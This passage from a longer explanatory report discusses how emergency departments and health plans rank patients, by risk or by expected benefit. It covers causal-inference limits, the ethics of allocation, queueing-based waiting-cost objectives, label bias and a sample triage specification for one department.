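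Nurses prioritize the patients who look sickest. Comparing past patients who waited with those who didn't can therefore make prompt care appear useless or even harmful, because the people who got it were sicker to begin with. The comparison would show the benefit of prompt care if chance had decided who waited.

No one can observe the same patient's outcome both with prompt care and after waiting. A randomised trial can still compare groups, because chance makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average. Without a trial, researchers have to rely on assumptions. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) lists four, including exchangeability, positivity and consistency. Applied to triage, exchangeability means that among patients with the same record, those who waited were no healthier than those who didn't.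 That fails whenever a nurse moves someone up for a reason she doesn't write down. Positivity means that some patients of every kind waited and some did not. That fails for cardiac arrest, because no department makes those patients wait. Consistency means that "prompt care" means the same thing throughout the data.

The fourth assumption, no interference, means that treating one patient does not affect another. A queue always violates it, since seeing one person now makes somebody else wait. Even a perfect estimate of one patient's benefit therefore leaves out how the delay affects everyone behind them.

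A trial that randomly delayed care for chemotherapy patients with a fever would be very hard to defend. Most of the evidence on ranking by benefit therefore comes from decisions about who gets a treatment or service, rather than how soon they get it.

### Does ranking by benefit work better?

In *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) trained a causal forest on data from two trials that had randomly assigned 10,672 people to an intensive blood pressure target (below 120) or a standard one (below 140). A causal forest repeatedly splits people into groups that respond differently to treatment and averages the results. Intensive treatment lowered the three-year risk of cardiovascular disease by 9.36 percentage points among people predicted to benefit, and by 1.65 points among people with a blood pressure of 130 or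 more, the usual candidates for treatment.

The two rules don't necessarily treat the same number of people, so this does not show which is better when places are limited. The gain also looks too large. According to *The High-benefit Approach*, a review by Inoue (2025), intensive treatment cut cardiovascular risk by 25% in one of the trials. At that rate, risk would fall by 9.36 percentage points only if 37% of the selected people would otherwise have developed cardiovascular disease within three years. They presumably responded better than average, but selecting people by estimated benefit also tends to pick those whose estimates are too high by chance. Inoue and colleagues say the approach needs validation.

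Chen and colleagues found that methods for predicting which patients will benefit from a treatment can fail on new patients. They applied 17 methods, including a causal forest, to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. One of their measures works like an AUC for benefit, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In one of the trials, a method based on random forests scored 0.97 on the patients it had learned from and 0.49 on other patients from the same trial. None of the 17 scored above 0.53 on those other patients. Aspirin may help most stroke patients about equally. If so, it is worrying that the methods reported large differences.

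The five trials in Sharma and Wilder's *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) cover cash grants, job training, sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and small school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. Ranking by predicted benefit clearly beat ranking by risk only in the trial of class sizes. When Sharma and Wilder let the ranking use people's actual results, which no real programme could do, benefit won in all five. (That version overstates the possible gain, since it also rewards people's good luck.)

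Sharma and Wilder also asked how much more weight a policymaker would have to give people at high risk before ranking by risk became better than ranking by benefit. Where ranking by benefit worked at all, the policymaker usually had to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much weight as someone at the 25th. So a moderate preference for the worst off does not by itself justify ignoring benefit, and poor estimates of benefit are a much stronger reason to do so.

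Health plans provide the closest test for clinical attention. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) studied 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. At first, all the clinics ranked patients for outreach by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September 2024, one group of clinics began ranking similar patients by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. Over the next four months, that group's patients had 92 fewer visits and stays per 1,000 patients per month than the 188 expected, a reduction of about half.

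Halving the rate by reordering a call list would be remarkable, and there are reasons to doubt it. The clinics were not randomised. Only 31% of patients took up the service, and among them the reduction was 208 visits per 1,000 per month. If the programme worked only through those patients, the reduction across everyone should have been about 64, but it was 92. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be due to chance, but the clinics may also have differed in something besides the ranking. Four of the five researchers worked for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and earns its money from avoided visits and stays.

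The change in which patients came first is easier to believe. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, only 20.4% of the top third overlapped. Ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses and practical problems such as an insurer refusing to pay for a drug, while ranking by risk favoured people with several chronic conditions and many previous visits. "Benefit" meant avoided visits and stays, so a patient whom a nurse made more comfortable at home counted as gaining nothing if their hospital use didn't change.

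Ranking by benefit can also find people whom other labels miss. Inoue reports that in an Oregon experiment, Medicaid coverage improved blood pressure most among people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. A model that predicts spending, like Optum's, would have ranked them near the bottom.

### Learning who benefits without ignoring need

If a programme always serves the people with the highest scores, its results can't show what would have happened to them without it. In *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, Wilder and Welle (2024) propose allocating places by a lottery in which a person's chance rises with their need. The neediest are very likely to get a place, the least needy are unlikely to, and people in the middle have closer to an even chance.

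The method chooses these chances to estimate the programme's average effect as precisely as possible while staying within the budget and reaching a required share of people in need. In its simplest version, a person with chance *p* of a place adds uncertainty to the estimate in proportion to 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*). This sum is 4 when *p* is 50%, about 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. Lowering a needy person's chance from 99% to 90% therefore removes most of the uncertainty they add, but takes away only a small part of their chance.

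Wilder and Welle tested the idea on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing support and 76,052 people released from jail. The designs kept 90% of the best possible targeting and needed roughly 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary randomised trial, while the usual alternative, comparing people just above and just below a strict cut-off, needed 4 to 10 times as many. The researchers simulated the effects of treatment, and neither dataset concerned clinical care.

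The design mainly shows whether a programme works on average. Finding out who gains most would take many more people, as the stroke trials suggest. Still, a health plan with 100 places and 1,000 plausible candidates could adopt it now. An emergency department could use it only for patients whom clinicians cannot rank, such as two stable people at level 3, and not for anyone in obvious danger.

### The worst off, the greatest benefit and equal chances

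Better estimates would not show that benefit *should* decide the order. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation, and that appeals to "medical need" often hide an ethical judgement. If so, the doctrine that only medical reasons may decide priority can rule out rank and wealth, but it doesn't determine whether the cancer patient or the patient with a fever should come first.

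One position gives priority to the worst off, which in practice usually means the sickest or those at highest risk. It fits the widely shared belief that people should try to rescue someone who is about to die, even if the attempt may fail. It also protects patients from being passed over because of a bad forecast. The main objection is that it can give a scarce resource to someone who gains almost nothing from it. Persad and colleagues add that it favours whoever is sickest today. If a hospital gives a liver to an acutely ill patient, someone whose disease is progressing slowly may later be just as ill and have no liver available. They consider this a fatal flaw when the shortage is permanent, although *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute their view.

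A second position aims for the greatest total benefit. If every life matters equally, preventing 120 deaths is better than preventing 10. British hospitals have applied a version of this to most liver transplants from brain-dead donors since 2018. As Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, one statistical model estimates survival on the waiting list and another estimates survival after a transplant. The patient with the most to gain from a particular liver generally gets the offer. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared several rules with the old system, in which each transplant centre allocated the livers it was offered. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. After the 2018 change, allocation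 shifted from younger towards older patients.

But total benefit does not depend on who receives it, and some ways of measuring it count against disabled people. Persad and colleagues give the example of quality-adjusted life-years, which multiply each year of life by a score for its quality. On a scale used by Britain's National Health Service, a year with moderately impaired mobility counted as 0.85 of a healthy year. Ten more years of life for someone with that impairment would then count the same as eight and a half for someone in perfect health, even if both valued their lives equally. Dropping the quality score doesn't fully solve the problem, because a chronic illness that shortens life also reduces the number of years a treatment can add.

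The philosopher John Harris rejects this way of counting. In *Why Kill the Cabin Boy?*, he repeats his long-held view that everyone who wants to live has an equal stake in the rest of their life, however long it turns out to be. *Combatting Covid-19* explicitly extends the principle to disability, health status and life expectancy. If claims are equal, it is natural to give people equal chances, for instance by drawing lots.

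A lottery would give the cancer patient and the patient with a fever the same chance of seeing a doctor first, although being seen quickly matters far more to one of them. First come, first served resembles a lottery but is less fair. Persad and colleagues point out that it favours people who are well informed, travel quickly and don't have to arrange childcare. Larrey made the same complaint about lightly wounded men who could walk to the surgeon. Equality could have a more modest role, which *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* calls a "guardrail". It would keep irrelevant facts such as ethnicity and income out of the ranking without deciding the order.

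Since each principle leaves out something important, most working schemes mix them. Persad and colleagues propose a "complete lives system", which gives priority to people who have not yet had the chance to live a full life. It also considers how long patients would survive and how many people a resource could save, and uses lotteries to choose between similar candidates. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the best chances. Critics call this ageism. Defenders reply that everyone passes through every age, so a rule that favours the young treats whole lives equally, though this does little for a 70-year-old who is ill now. Persad and colleagues designed the system for life-saving resources in permanent shortage and say that it would be premature to apply it to all health care, so it should not be used to reorder a waiting room.

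The British liver scheme is also a mixture. According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, patients who will die soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time, and the benefit score applies to patients on the ordinary list. The main weakness of such mixtures is that somebody has to choose the weights, and patients may be unable to see them. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the benefit score uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor. In *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), written on behalf of liver patients, PSC Support complains that the weight given to each is unclear and asks for independent review of the algorithm.

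### When the scarce good is minutes

A patient who goes second in a waiting room usually gets the same care a little later, whereas one who loses the last ventilator to somebody else may die without it. The benefit of seeing a waiting patient sooner is therefore the harm that a shorter wait would prevent, so the useful quantity is how much harm the patient suffers for each unit of time they wait.

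For most patients, this harm is small. *Impact of Total Ischemic Time on Clinical Outcomes* cites a finding by De Luca that each 30-minute delay in reopening a blocked artery after a heart attack raised the risk of dying within a year by 7.5%. If the effect is proportional to time, the average 8-minute delay from undertriage in the Kaiser audit would raise that risk by 2%. For a patient with a 10% risk, that is 0.2 percentage points, or one extra death among 500 such patients. A ventilator that cut a patient's risk of death from 80% to 50% would do 150 times as much good as avoiding that delay.

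Even the figure for heart attacks is uncertain. The study that cites it found more deaths after longer delays, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Impact of chest pain center quality control indicators on mortality risk* linked several kinds of delay to higher mortality among patients whose hearts were already failing. *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality in STEMI With Cardiogenic Shock* (Saito, Inohara and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier results for patients in shock as mixed. All these results are hard to interpret because hospitals don't delay patients at random.

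The case against treating the sickest first is weaker when scarcity is temporary. Persad and colleagues accept the rule in that situation, because staff can treat the sickest person and then the next, but they warn that the next person isn't guaranteed a turn. In a crowded department, new and sicker patients can keep arriving ahead of someone at level 3 until that person is in danger too. Priority by severity is safe only if staff reassess the people who are waiting and eventually raise the priority of those who have waited a long time.

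Most of the objection about disability also disappears if the hospital ranks patients by benefit but counts each preventable death equally. It can then decide which of two people with sepsis should get antibiotics first without knowing how many years each will live afterwards or whether either uses a wheelchair.

An estimate of benefit can still be wrong in a way that hurts chronically ill people. A model may underestimate how much prompt care helps patients with several serious illnesses because doctors treated similar patients less aggressively in the past, or because the data contain very few of them. So ranking patients by their risk without prompt care seems the better default in an emergency department. Staff could move a patient up when there is good evidence that speed helps, as with a fever during chemotherapy, but moving a high-risk patient down should require a clinician's judgement,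 not just a low predicted benefit. The dying cancer patient would still need pain relief soon, which might take a nurse only a few minutes.

A care programme with 100 places is closer to the ventilator case. The person ranked 101st may never get a nurse, rather than just waiting an hour longer for one, so the choice between risk and benefit matters more. Health plans also have less reason to guess who will benefit, because they can assign some places at random and find out whom the programme helps.

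## How can an objective be written so that it tracks clinical need?

To train a model to rank emergency patients by their risk without prompt care, a hospital has to turn that goal into a label, choose the inputs, decide how heavily to penalize waiting, and specify what the software may never do. The label comes first because the other choices depend on how far the hospital can trust it.

### Repairing the label

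A label that counts only deaths treats rescued patients as if they had never been in danger. The simplest fix is to count rescues too, so that a patient with anaphylaxis who gets adrenaline and goes home becomes a positive example, as does a pneumonia patient with asthma who survives in intensive care. The Kaiser clinicians' list of critical treatments is a reasonable starting point without the injected psychiatric drugs, because their use may partly reflect whom staff chose to restrain. Adding transfers from an ordinary ward to intensive care within a day would include patients whom the Johns Hopkins definition leaves out.

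Lumping such events together lets the most common ones dominate what the model learns. Suppose that in 10,000 visits, 200 patients need a lifesaving treatment and another 800 need intravenous antibiotics within a few hours. Antibiotic cases then make up four-fifths of the positive examples, so the model mostly learns who gets antibiotics. A 10% chance of needing a breathing tube also counts the same as a 10% chance of needing intravenous antibiotics. It is better to predict the events separately, then combine the predictions, weighting each event by how serious it is.

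Any list of treatments leaves out patients whose illness staff never recognised. Philip and Ozkaya found missed strokes in later records, and a hospital could do the same for other conditions by linking its visit records to admissions elsewhere and deaths at home. But follow-up can widen a gap between groups. In the earlier example, the label caught 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another that was equally ill. If later records recover half of the missed cases in both groups, the figures become 90% and 80%, and the gap halves. If the second group lives too far away to come back, only the first group's missed cases are recovered. The figures then become 90% and 60%, and the label is more biased. Death registers are the safest link because they don't depend on patients returning, but they add few cases.

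Clinicians can review the cases that records leave unclear, but their time is limited. In the hypothetical department of 1,000 arrivals, 7 of the 837 unflagged patients needed immediate care, so a reviewer choosing charts at random would read about 120 to find each one. It makes more sense to review the chart of every patient who came back, died or left without being seen, plus a random sample of the rest, weighted to represent all the remaining patients. Reviewers should know each patient's outcome, because the label is meant to record who was in danger, including patients nobody could have identified at the time. Hindsight would be unfair if the review were judging a nurse's decision.

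Clinicians' judgement is sometimes biased, and patients' own reports then make a better label. The best evidence concerns arthritis of the knee. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than others even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally damaged. This seemed to point to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the grading scale was developed decades ago from white British patients. In 2021, researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict each patient's reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

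| Gap in reported pain | Share that radiologists' grades explain | Share that the network explains |
|---|---|---|
| Between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| By income | 16% | 32% |
| By education | 8% | 30% |

The network was given only the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of the pain that shows in the knee. It predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups, which suggests it wasn't just detecting patients' race from the X-ray and guessing their pain from that. A network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have missed the same sources of pain that radiologists miss. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size. More than half of the gap remains unexplained, and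 nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses.

An emergency department could ask patients the next day how bad the worst part of the wait was and whether help came in time. Their answers would capture the pain of a kidney stone, which a list of deaths and intensive care stays leaves out. But patients who died can't answer, and people who speak little English probably won't reply to a text message in English, so the objective should include these reports in addition to clinical events.

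*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* offers a way to compare candidate labels before building the final model. It scores how much the data for Black and White patients differ under each label. Among high-risk patients, the difference was 0.47 when the label was total cost and indistinguishable from zero when it was active chronic conditions, which agrees with what Obermeyer and colleagues found by retraining. The score is a useful screen, but a randomly assigned label would presumably pass it too.

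A hospital should record why it chose its objective. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a consensus statement, recommends that dataset owners record who chose each label and how they produced it, and highlight labels that rest on individual discretion or stand in for something else. Hospital admission is both kinds of label, since it depends on a clinician's judgment and is a proxy for clinical need.

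### Choosing the inputs

Developers usually give a model every input they have, on the theory that it will ignore the useless ones. According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, this works when the label differs from need only by random noise. With a biased label it can fail, and their theorem shows when. Write *N* for need, *f*(*X*) for the score from the original inputs and *f*(*X*, *Z*) for the score after adding a feature *Z*. Then

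E[(*f*(*X*, *Z*) − *N*)²] − E[(*f*(*X*) − *N*)²] ≥ −2 E[Cov(*f*(*X*, *Z*), *N* | *X*)].

The left side is how much the new feature increases the error in predicting need. Suppose that among patients with the same original inputs, the fuller score tends to fall as need rises. Then the covariance is negative and the right side is positive, so the feature has made predictions of need worse, however much it improved predictions of the label.

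This situation arises quite easily. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain it with arrests. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest, but that person is also more likely to be arrested again. The same pattern can occur in hospitals. Suppose two patients each made three emergency visits last year, and one lives across the road from the hospital while the other lives an hour away. The distant patient was probably sicker each time, to have made the trip, but is less likely to make a fourth visit. A model that predicts visits or spending will use the distance to rank that patient lower.

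They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the data from the care-management study. Two models predicted next year's spending. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out those for past spending, age, sex and race. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. Because the test removed all 22 inputs together, it can't show which of them made the larger model perform worse, though past spending seems the most likely cause. The same exclusions would not suit an emergency department, where a model without the patient's sex could not easily flag a possible ectopic pregnancy.

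Whether a model should include race depends on the label it is trained to predict. Including race can correct for incomplete records. Suppose doctors have recorded every illness that White patients have but only two-thirds of those that Black patients have. A Black patient with two illnesses on file then has three on average, and a model that uses race can allow for the missing one. But this works only if the label is sound. When Licoppe and colleagues added race to a model that predicts admission, Black patients' scores fell. A hospital should therefore keep race out of the score until reviewed cases show that it improves predictions of *need*. Until then, it should hold race in a separate file for checking errors.

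The case for using insurance status is weaker. It might identify patients who delayed coming in because of the cost and are sicker than they look, but a nurse can ask how long the symptoms have lasted. Insurance status also predicts how hospitals treat patients. Staff at Yale passed over Medicaid patients more often than privately insured ones, and a model trained on any result of those decisions could learn to pass over Medicaid patients too.

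The model should use records of past care that reflect the patient's physical condition, such as a recent stay in intensive care, a course of chemotherapy or a prescription for insulin. The Kaiser nurses seem to have given such facts too little weight. The model should leave out last year's bills and number of visits, which reflect access to care at least as much as they reflect health. An empty history should have its own value, because a model that treats it as good health will underestimate the needs of the patients the hospital knows least about. The nurse's triage level should also be left out, because it would carry the nurse's errors into software that is supposed to provide a second opinion.

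### Pricing a minute of waiting

In a queue, a mistake usually causes delay. The *cμ* rule, a standard rule in queueing theory, gives priority to the patient with the highest *c* × *μ*. Here *c* is the harm a patient suffers for each unit of time they wait, and *μ* is their service rate, which is one divided by their expected treatment time.

Comparing two patients who are next to each other in the queue shows why. If A goes first, B waits an extra 1/*μ*<sub>A</sub>, a weighted delay of *c*<sub>B</sub>/*μ*<sub>A</sub>. If B goes first, the weighted delay for A is *c*<sub>A</sub>/*μ*<sub>B</sub>. A should go first when *c*<sub>B</sub>/*μ*<sub>A</sub> < *c*<sub>A</sub>/*μ*<sub>B</sub>, which rearranges to *c*<sub>A</sub>*μ*<sub>A</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>*μ*<sub>B</sub>. In the earlier example, the patient with the cut scores 1 × 1/10 = 0.1 and the patient with chest pain scores 20 × 1/60 = 0.33,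 so the patient with chest pain goes first.

For many illnesses, the second hour of waiting does more harm than the first. Ding and colleagues describe a generalised version of the rule that replaces *c* with the harm of the next minute, given how long the patient has already waited. This version minimises average harm when the queue is very busy and harm rises faster the longer patients wait. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) proposes a different index that matched the lowest average harm of any rule in all its simulations. Few emergency departments will need that refinement before they have estimates of harm that they trust.

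The harder problem is that nobody knows *c* when a patient arrives, because it depends on what is wrong with them. Sun, Argon and Ziya, in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, replace *c* with the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one patient has a 30% chance of a condition that costs 10 per hour of waiting and a 70% chance of one that costs 1. The expected cost is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 per hour. A second patient definitely has a condition that costs 3 per hour. If both will take equally long to treat, the first patient should be treated first.

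Software that diagnoses patients before ranking them gets this wrong. It picks the likelier condition, so it classes the first patient as mild, with a harm of 1, and puts them behind the second. If each treatment takes an hour, that order causes 3.7 units of harm instead of 3. Because the ranking ignores how likely the severe condition is, it treats patients with a 5%, 30% and 45% chance of it as equally mild, although their expected harms are 1.45, 3.7 and 5.05.

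In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) offer a partial fix for systems that output only a class. They assign each predicted class the average true cost of the cases in it. For example, if a mild case has a cost of 1 and a severe case has a cost of 10, and 20 of every 100 patients classed as mild are really severe, the class gets a cost of 2.8. They prove that this is close to the best possible rule for a congested queue that sorts by predicted class, and illustrate it with human reviewers who check toxic online comments. Among patients classed as mild, the rule still treats one with a 5% chance of being severe the same as one with a 45% chance.

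An objective tracks clinical need better when it uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. In *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025) trained a sepsis model on records of 110,204 hospital admissions, then compared queues ordered by its yes-or-no predictions with queues ordered by finer-grained, calibrated risk estimates. The finer-grained estimates consistently led to less harmful delays. The model used only age, sex and septic episodes, so a hospital doesn't need detailed patient records to benefit from this approach.

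Calibration matters more here than for a single ranking. If the 30% in the example should have been 10%, the expected cost is 1.9 and the patient belongs behind the one whose cost is certain to be 3. When software adds up the chances of several conditions, one overconfident model can move its patients ahead of everyone else's. In the simulations in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025), misclassified jobs did more damage when their costs differed widely and when more jobs were waiting. An error rate that is harmless when few patients are waiting may therefore cause harm when many are.

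In *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing*, Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem train the model to choose the place in the queue directly, without naming a disease. According to Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026), they used 112,120 chest X-rays and asked clinicians to rank the urgency of 13 lung conditions. An image model then sorted the X-rays into four queues, either from a diagnosis or directly. The direct method cut the total waiting cost by more than 30%, and their theory shows that the two methods are equally good only if the diagnosis is always right.

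That figure measures cost in a simulation, so it doesn't mean that waits fell by 30%. Both methods also took the clinicians' ranking as the truth, so the result shows how well each performs under those costs but not whether the costs are right. A system that diagnosed first but kept its probabilities would presumably close part of the gap. It would also give a nurse something to check, since "possible collapsed lung" is easier to dispute than "queue 2".

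The objective has to include a penalty for delay for every condition, including those that no model looks for. Leaving out a dangerous disease has the same effect as treating it like a normal scan. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 devices that move suspicious scans up a radiologist's queue, and most of them look for a single disease. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated queues of brain scans with several devices running at once. Patients with the targeted diseases waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. Ranking the flagged scans by disease, instead of treating them as one group, usually helped the top-ranked disease more, but it delayed the lower-ranked ones.

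### Who sets the costs

Asking clinicians to rank conditions is a natural start, but a ranking doesn't show how much worse one condition is than another, and that can change the order in which patients are seen. If the severe condition in the example causes 7 units of harm per hour instead of 10, the expected harm for the patient with the uncertain diagnosis is 2.8, and they are seen second.

A hospital could infer the ratios from its staff's past decisions, as Ding and colleagues did in Vancouver. That would build the staff's habits into the objective, such as giving little extra weight to patients who have already waited past their target time. When level 2 and level 3 patients were both waiting at those hospitals, staff took a level 3 patient first 57% of the time, so their habits are far from the official scale, which could be good or bad.

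Research on delays gives an independent check for some conditions. Shen and colleagues cite estimates that each hour of delay in treating sepsis goes with a 4 to 8% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, a patient with a 15% risk of death loses 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points an hour. The figure for a tear in the aorta near the heart was 0.5 to 2 points, so the two conditions deserve similar costs. (Both estimates have the usual weakness that nobody delayed patients at random.)

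No study can determine how many hours of kidney stone pain are as bad as one percentage point of extra risk of death. That is an ethical judgement, like the choice between severity, risk and benefit. Patients should therefore join nurses and doctors on the panel that decides how much weight each harm gets. The hospital should publish the weights, and managers with a revenue target should not be able to change them.

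Costs also affect how many patients the software flags. *Machine Learning for Queue Prioritization* (Yilmaz, 2022) studied a service with one priority queue and found that the cut-off with the lowest waiting cost trades some specificity for a larger gain in sensitivity. This implies that developers who choose a cut-off from the model's error rates alone will tend to flag too few patients.

### Limits on what the software may do

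Even well-chosen penalties for triage errors are based on guesses, so a specification also needs limits that hold when those guesses are wrong. All of these limits lead to some overtriage.

An objective can include a **maximum wait**, because someone is always at the bottom of a ranking. DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* reports that when AI ordered the queue for emergency CT scans, the 90th-percentile wait fell by 43 minutes for scans with actionable findings. For the other scans, the median wait also fell, but the 90th percentile rose by 14 minutes. Some of that increase is an intended effect of ranking, but the patients with the longest waits also include those whose illness the label doesn't count.

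The Canadian scale states its limits as percentages, such as seeing 90% of level 3 patients within 30 minutes. A department can meet that target even if the other 10% wait all night. A safer rule is to reassess every patient who reaches the limit and keep raising their priority afterwards. If 40 patients a day reach the limit and one has become urgent, moving all 40 up would overtriage 39. Reassessing them at three minutes each takes two hours of a nurse's time and overtriages only those whom the nurse misjudges.

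An objective can set **a minimum sensitivity for each group**, so that a tool can't qualify on a good average while serving one group badly. Suppose 200 of a group's 10,000 visits are critical, and the tool flags 130 of them (65%). To reach a minimum of 75%, the hospital has to catch 20 more. If visits just below the cut-off have a 4% risk of being critical, it must flag another 500, and 480 of those flags will be false alarms. In general, catching one more critical visit at a risk of *p* adds (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms, or 24 here.

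The hospital could lower the cut-off for that group alone, but it would then flag a patient in the group with a 4% risk score and not a patient outside it with the same score. That is hard to defend unless reviewed cases show that the scores understate the group's risk. Lowering the cut-off for everyone avoids this inconsistency and catches more emergencies among the other patients, but it roughly doubles the false alarms if those patients are as numerous and similar in risk. Sensitivity floors are hard to check for small groups. If a tool catches 15 of 20 critical patients, its true sensitivity could easily be anything from 51% to 91%.

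In the hypothetical department, the nurses' scale flagged 13 of the 20 patients who needed immediate care and 150 others. Suppose the department adds a tool that can raise the priority a nurse assigns but not lower it. Suppose also that the tool by itself would flag 14 of the 20 and 100 others, and that the nurses' scale also flagged 10 of those 14 and 40 of those 100.

| | Urgent patients flagged | False alarms |
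|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 13 | 150 |
| Tool alone | 14 | 100 |
| Nurses, with a tool that can only raise | 17 | 210 |

The tool alone does better than the nurses on both counts, but it misses three people whom they would have caught. The one-way rule catches four more people than the nurses do, with 15 false alarms for each extra person caught. It also makes the urgent group 39% larger, and without more staff, the people in it will wait longer. The department also loses much of TriageGO's appeal, since that tool moved many patients down from level 3. The rule seems worth these drawbacks until somebody follows up the patients who move down and shows that they were safe.

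**Referral when the software is unsure.** One popular technique, conformal prediction, reports a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Shen and colleagues point out that for a yes-or-no event, this set contains both answers unless one is nearly certain. A department that sent every patient whose set contained both to a doctor would refer most of those who might be ill.

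Plain triggers for a second look are more practical, such as a missing vital sign, a history taken without a needed interpreter, or a two-level gap between the nurse's triage rating and the software's. Sun and colleagues find that extra time spent on sorting helps most when the queue is neither very short nor overwhelmed, so a second look should be quick and only for some patients. If a senior clinician reviews 10 of the day's 200 arrivals for three minutes each, the reviews take half an hour. If those 10 wait at level 2 until they are reviewed and only one belongs there, nine are overtriaged for a few minutes.

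### A specification for one emergency department

The specification below is for adults. Its costs and cut-offs are invented starting points for a local panel to change. Each patient falls under the worst outcome that applies to them.

| Outcome | Waiting cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Death within three days, or a need for lifesaving treatment | 100 |
| A time-critical diagnosis, such as sepsis, stroke or a tear in the aorta | 50 |
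| Severe pain or distress that simple measures do not relieve | 10 |
| None of these | 1 |

| Part | What it says |
|---|---|
| Goal | See patients in the order that least harms those who are waiting. |
| Label | Predict the four outcomes separately. Take them from treatment records, death registers, diagnoses at any hospital in the next seven days and patients' next-day reports, with clinicians reviewing unclear cases. Do not use admission, spending, number of tests or the nurse's level. |
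| Inputs | Use age, sex, pregnancy, complaint, vital signs, drugs, diagnoses and recent intensive care, and mark missing facts as missing. Leave out race, insurance, postcode, past spending and number of visits. |
| Expected cost | Multiply each outcome's calibrated probability by its cost and add the results. |
| Decision rule | The nurse first asks ESI questions A and B and records a level. The software moves anyone else with an expected cost of 5 or more up to level 2. Within level 2, and among everyone below it, the highest expected cost goes first, plus 1 for each hour waited. Expected treatment time breaks near-ties. The ESI's resource count decides only which area treats the patient. |
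| Maximum wait | A nurse reassesses level 2 patients every 10 minutes and others every hour. After four hours, a patient goes ahead of everyone below level 2. |
| Floor | At least 75% of patients with either of the first two outcomes reach level 1 or 2, in every group large enough to measure. If a group falls short, the cut-off of 5 comes down for everyone. |
| Lowering a priority | Only a clinician may do this, with a written reason. |
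| Referral | A senior clinician sees anyone with a missing vital sign, no needed interpreter, or a two-level gap between nurse and software. The patient waits at the higher level. |
| Management | Managers see waiting times separately for each level and outcome. Nobody changes the costs or the cut-off because the department is full. |

With a cut-off of 5, a chance of just over 4% of the first outcome, or just over 8% of the second, is enough to place a patient in level 2. The floor is ambitious, given that the Kaiser nurses' sensitivity was 66% by a somewhat different definition. The department should expect more patients in level 2 than it has now.

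Four patients show how the rule works. The probabilities are again invented.

| Patient | Lifesaving treatment or death | Time-critical diagnosis | Severe pain | None | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever during chemotherapy | 5% | 25% | 0% | 70% | 18.2 |
| Kidney stone | 0% | 1% | 90% | 9% | 9.6 |
| Aged 70, diabetes, chest pain | 2% | 10% | 3% | 85% | 8.2 |
| Aged 20, healthy, chest pain | 0% | 1% | 3% | 96% | 1.8 |

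The ESI puts the first two at level 2 and doesn't rank them. The last two are Hinson and Levin's hypothetical pair, who wait at level 3 with identical priority. Under this specification, the patient with a fever goes first, and the 70-year-old moves up to level 2 while the 20-year-old stays below it. A patient in the last days of cancer would score close to 100, because the software predicts death without accounting for whether faster care could prevent it. A doctor who knows the patient can lower that priority.

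If severe pain counted for 20 instead of 10, the order of the first two would change, with the kidney stone ahead of the fever. The panel should include someone who has had a kidney stone.

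## What audits would show whether the system still follows clinical need?

A specification states only what a hospital intends. To find out whether patients in danger go first, the hospital has to check the software before buying it, before switching it on, and for as long as staff use it. Some evidence is available only before nurses act on the software's advice, because their actions change the outcomes that would have shown whether it was right.

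### Before purchase

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) describe an audit based on their work with hospitals, insurers and regulators. The first step is to list every algorithm in use, which can be difficult because many organisations keep no central record. They suggest searching databases for variable names containing words such as "score", "risk" or "predict".

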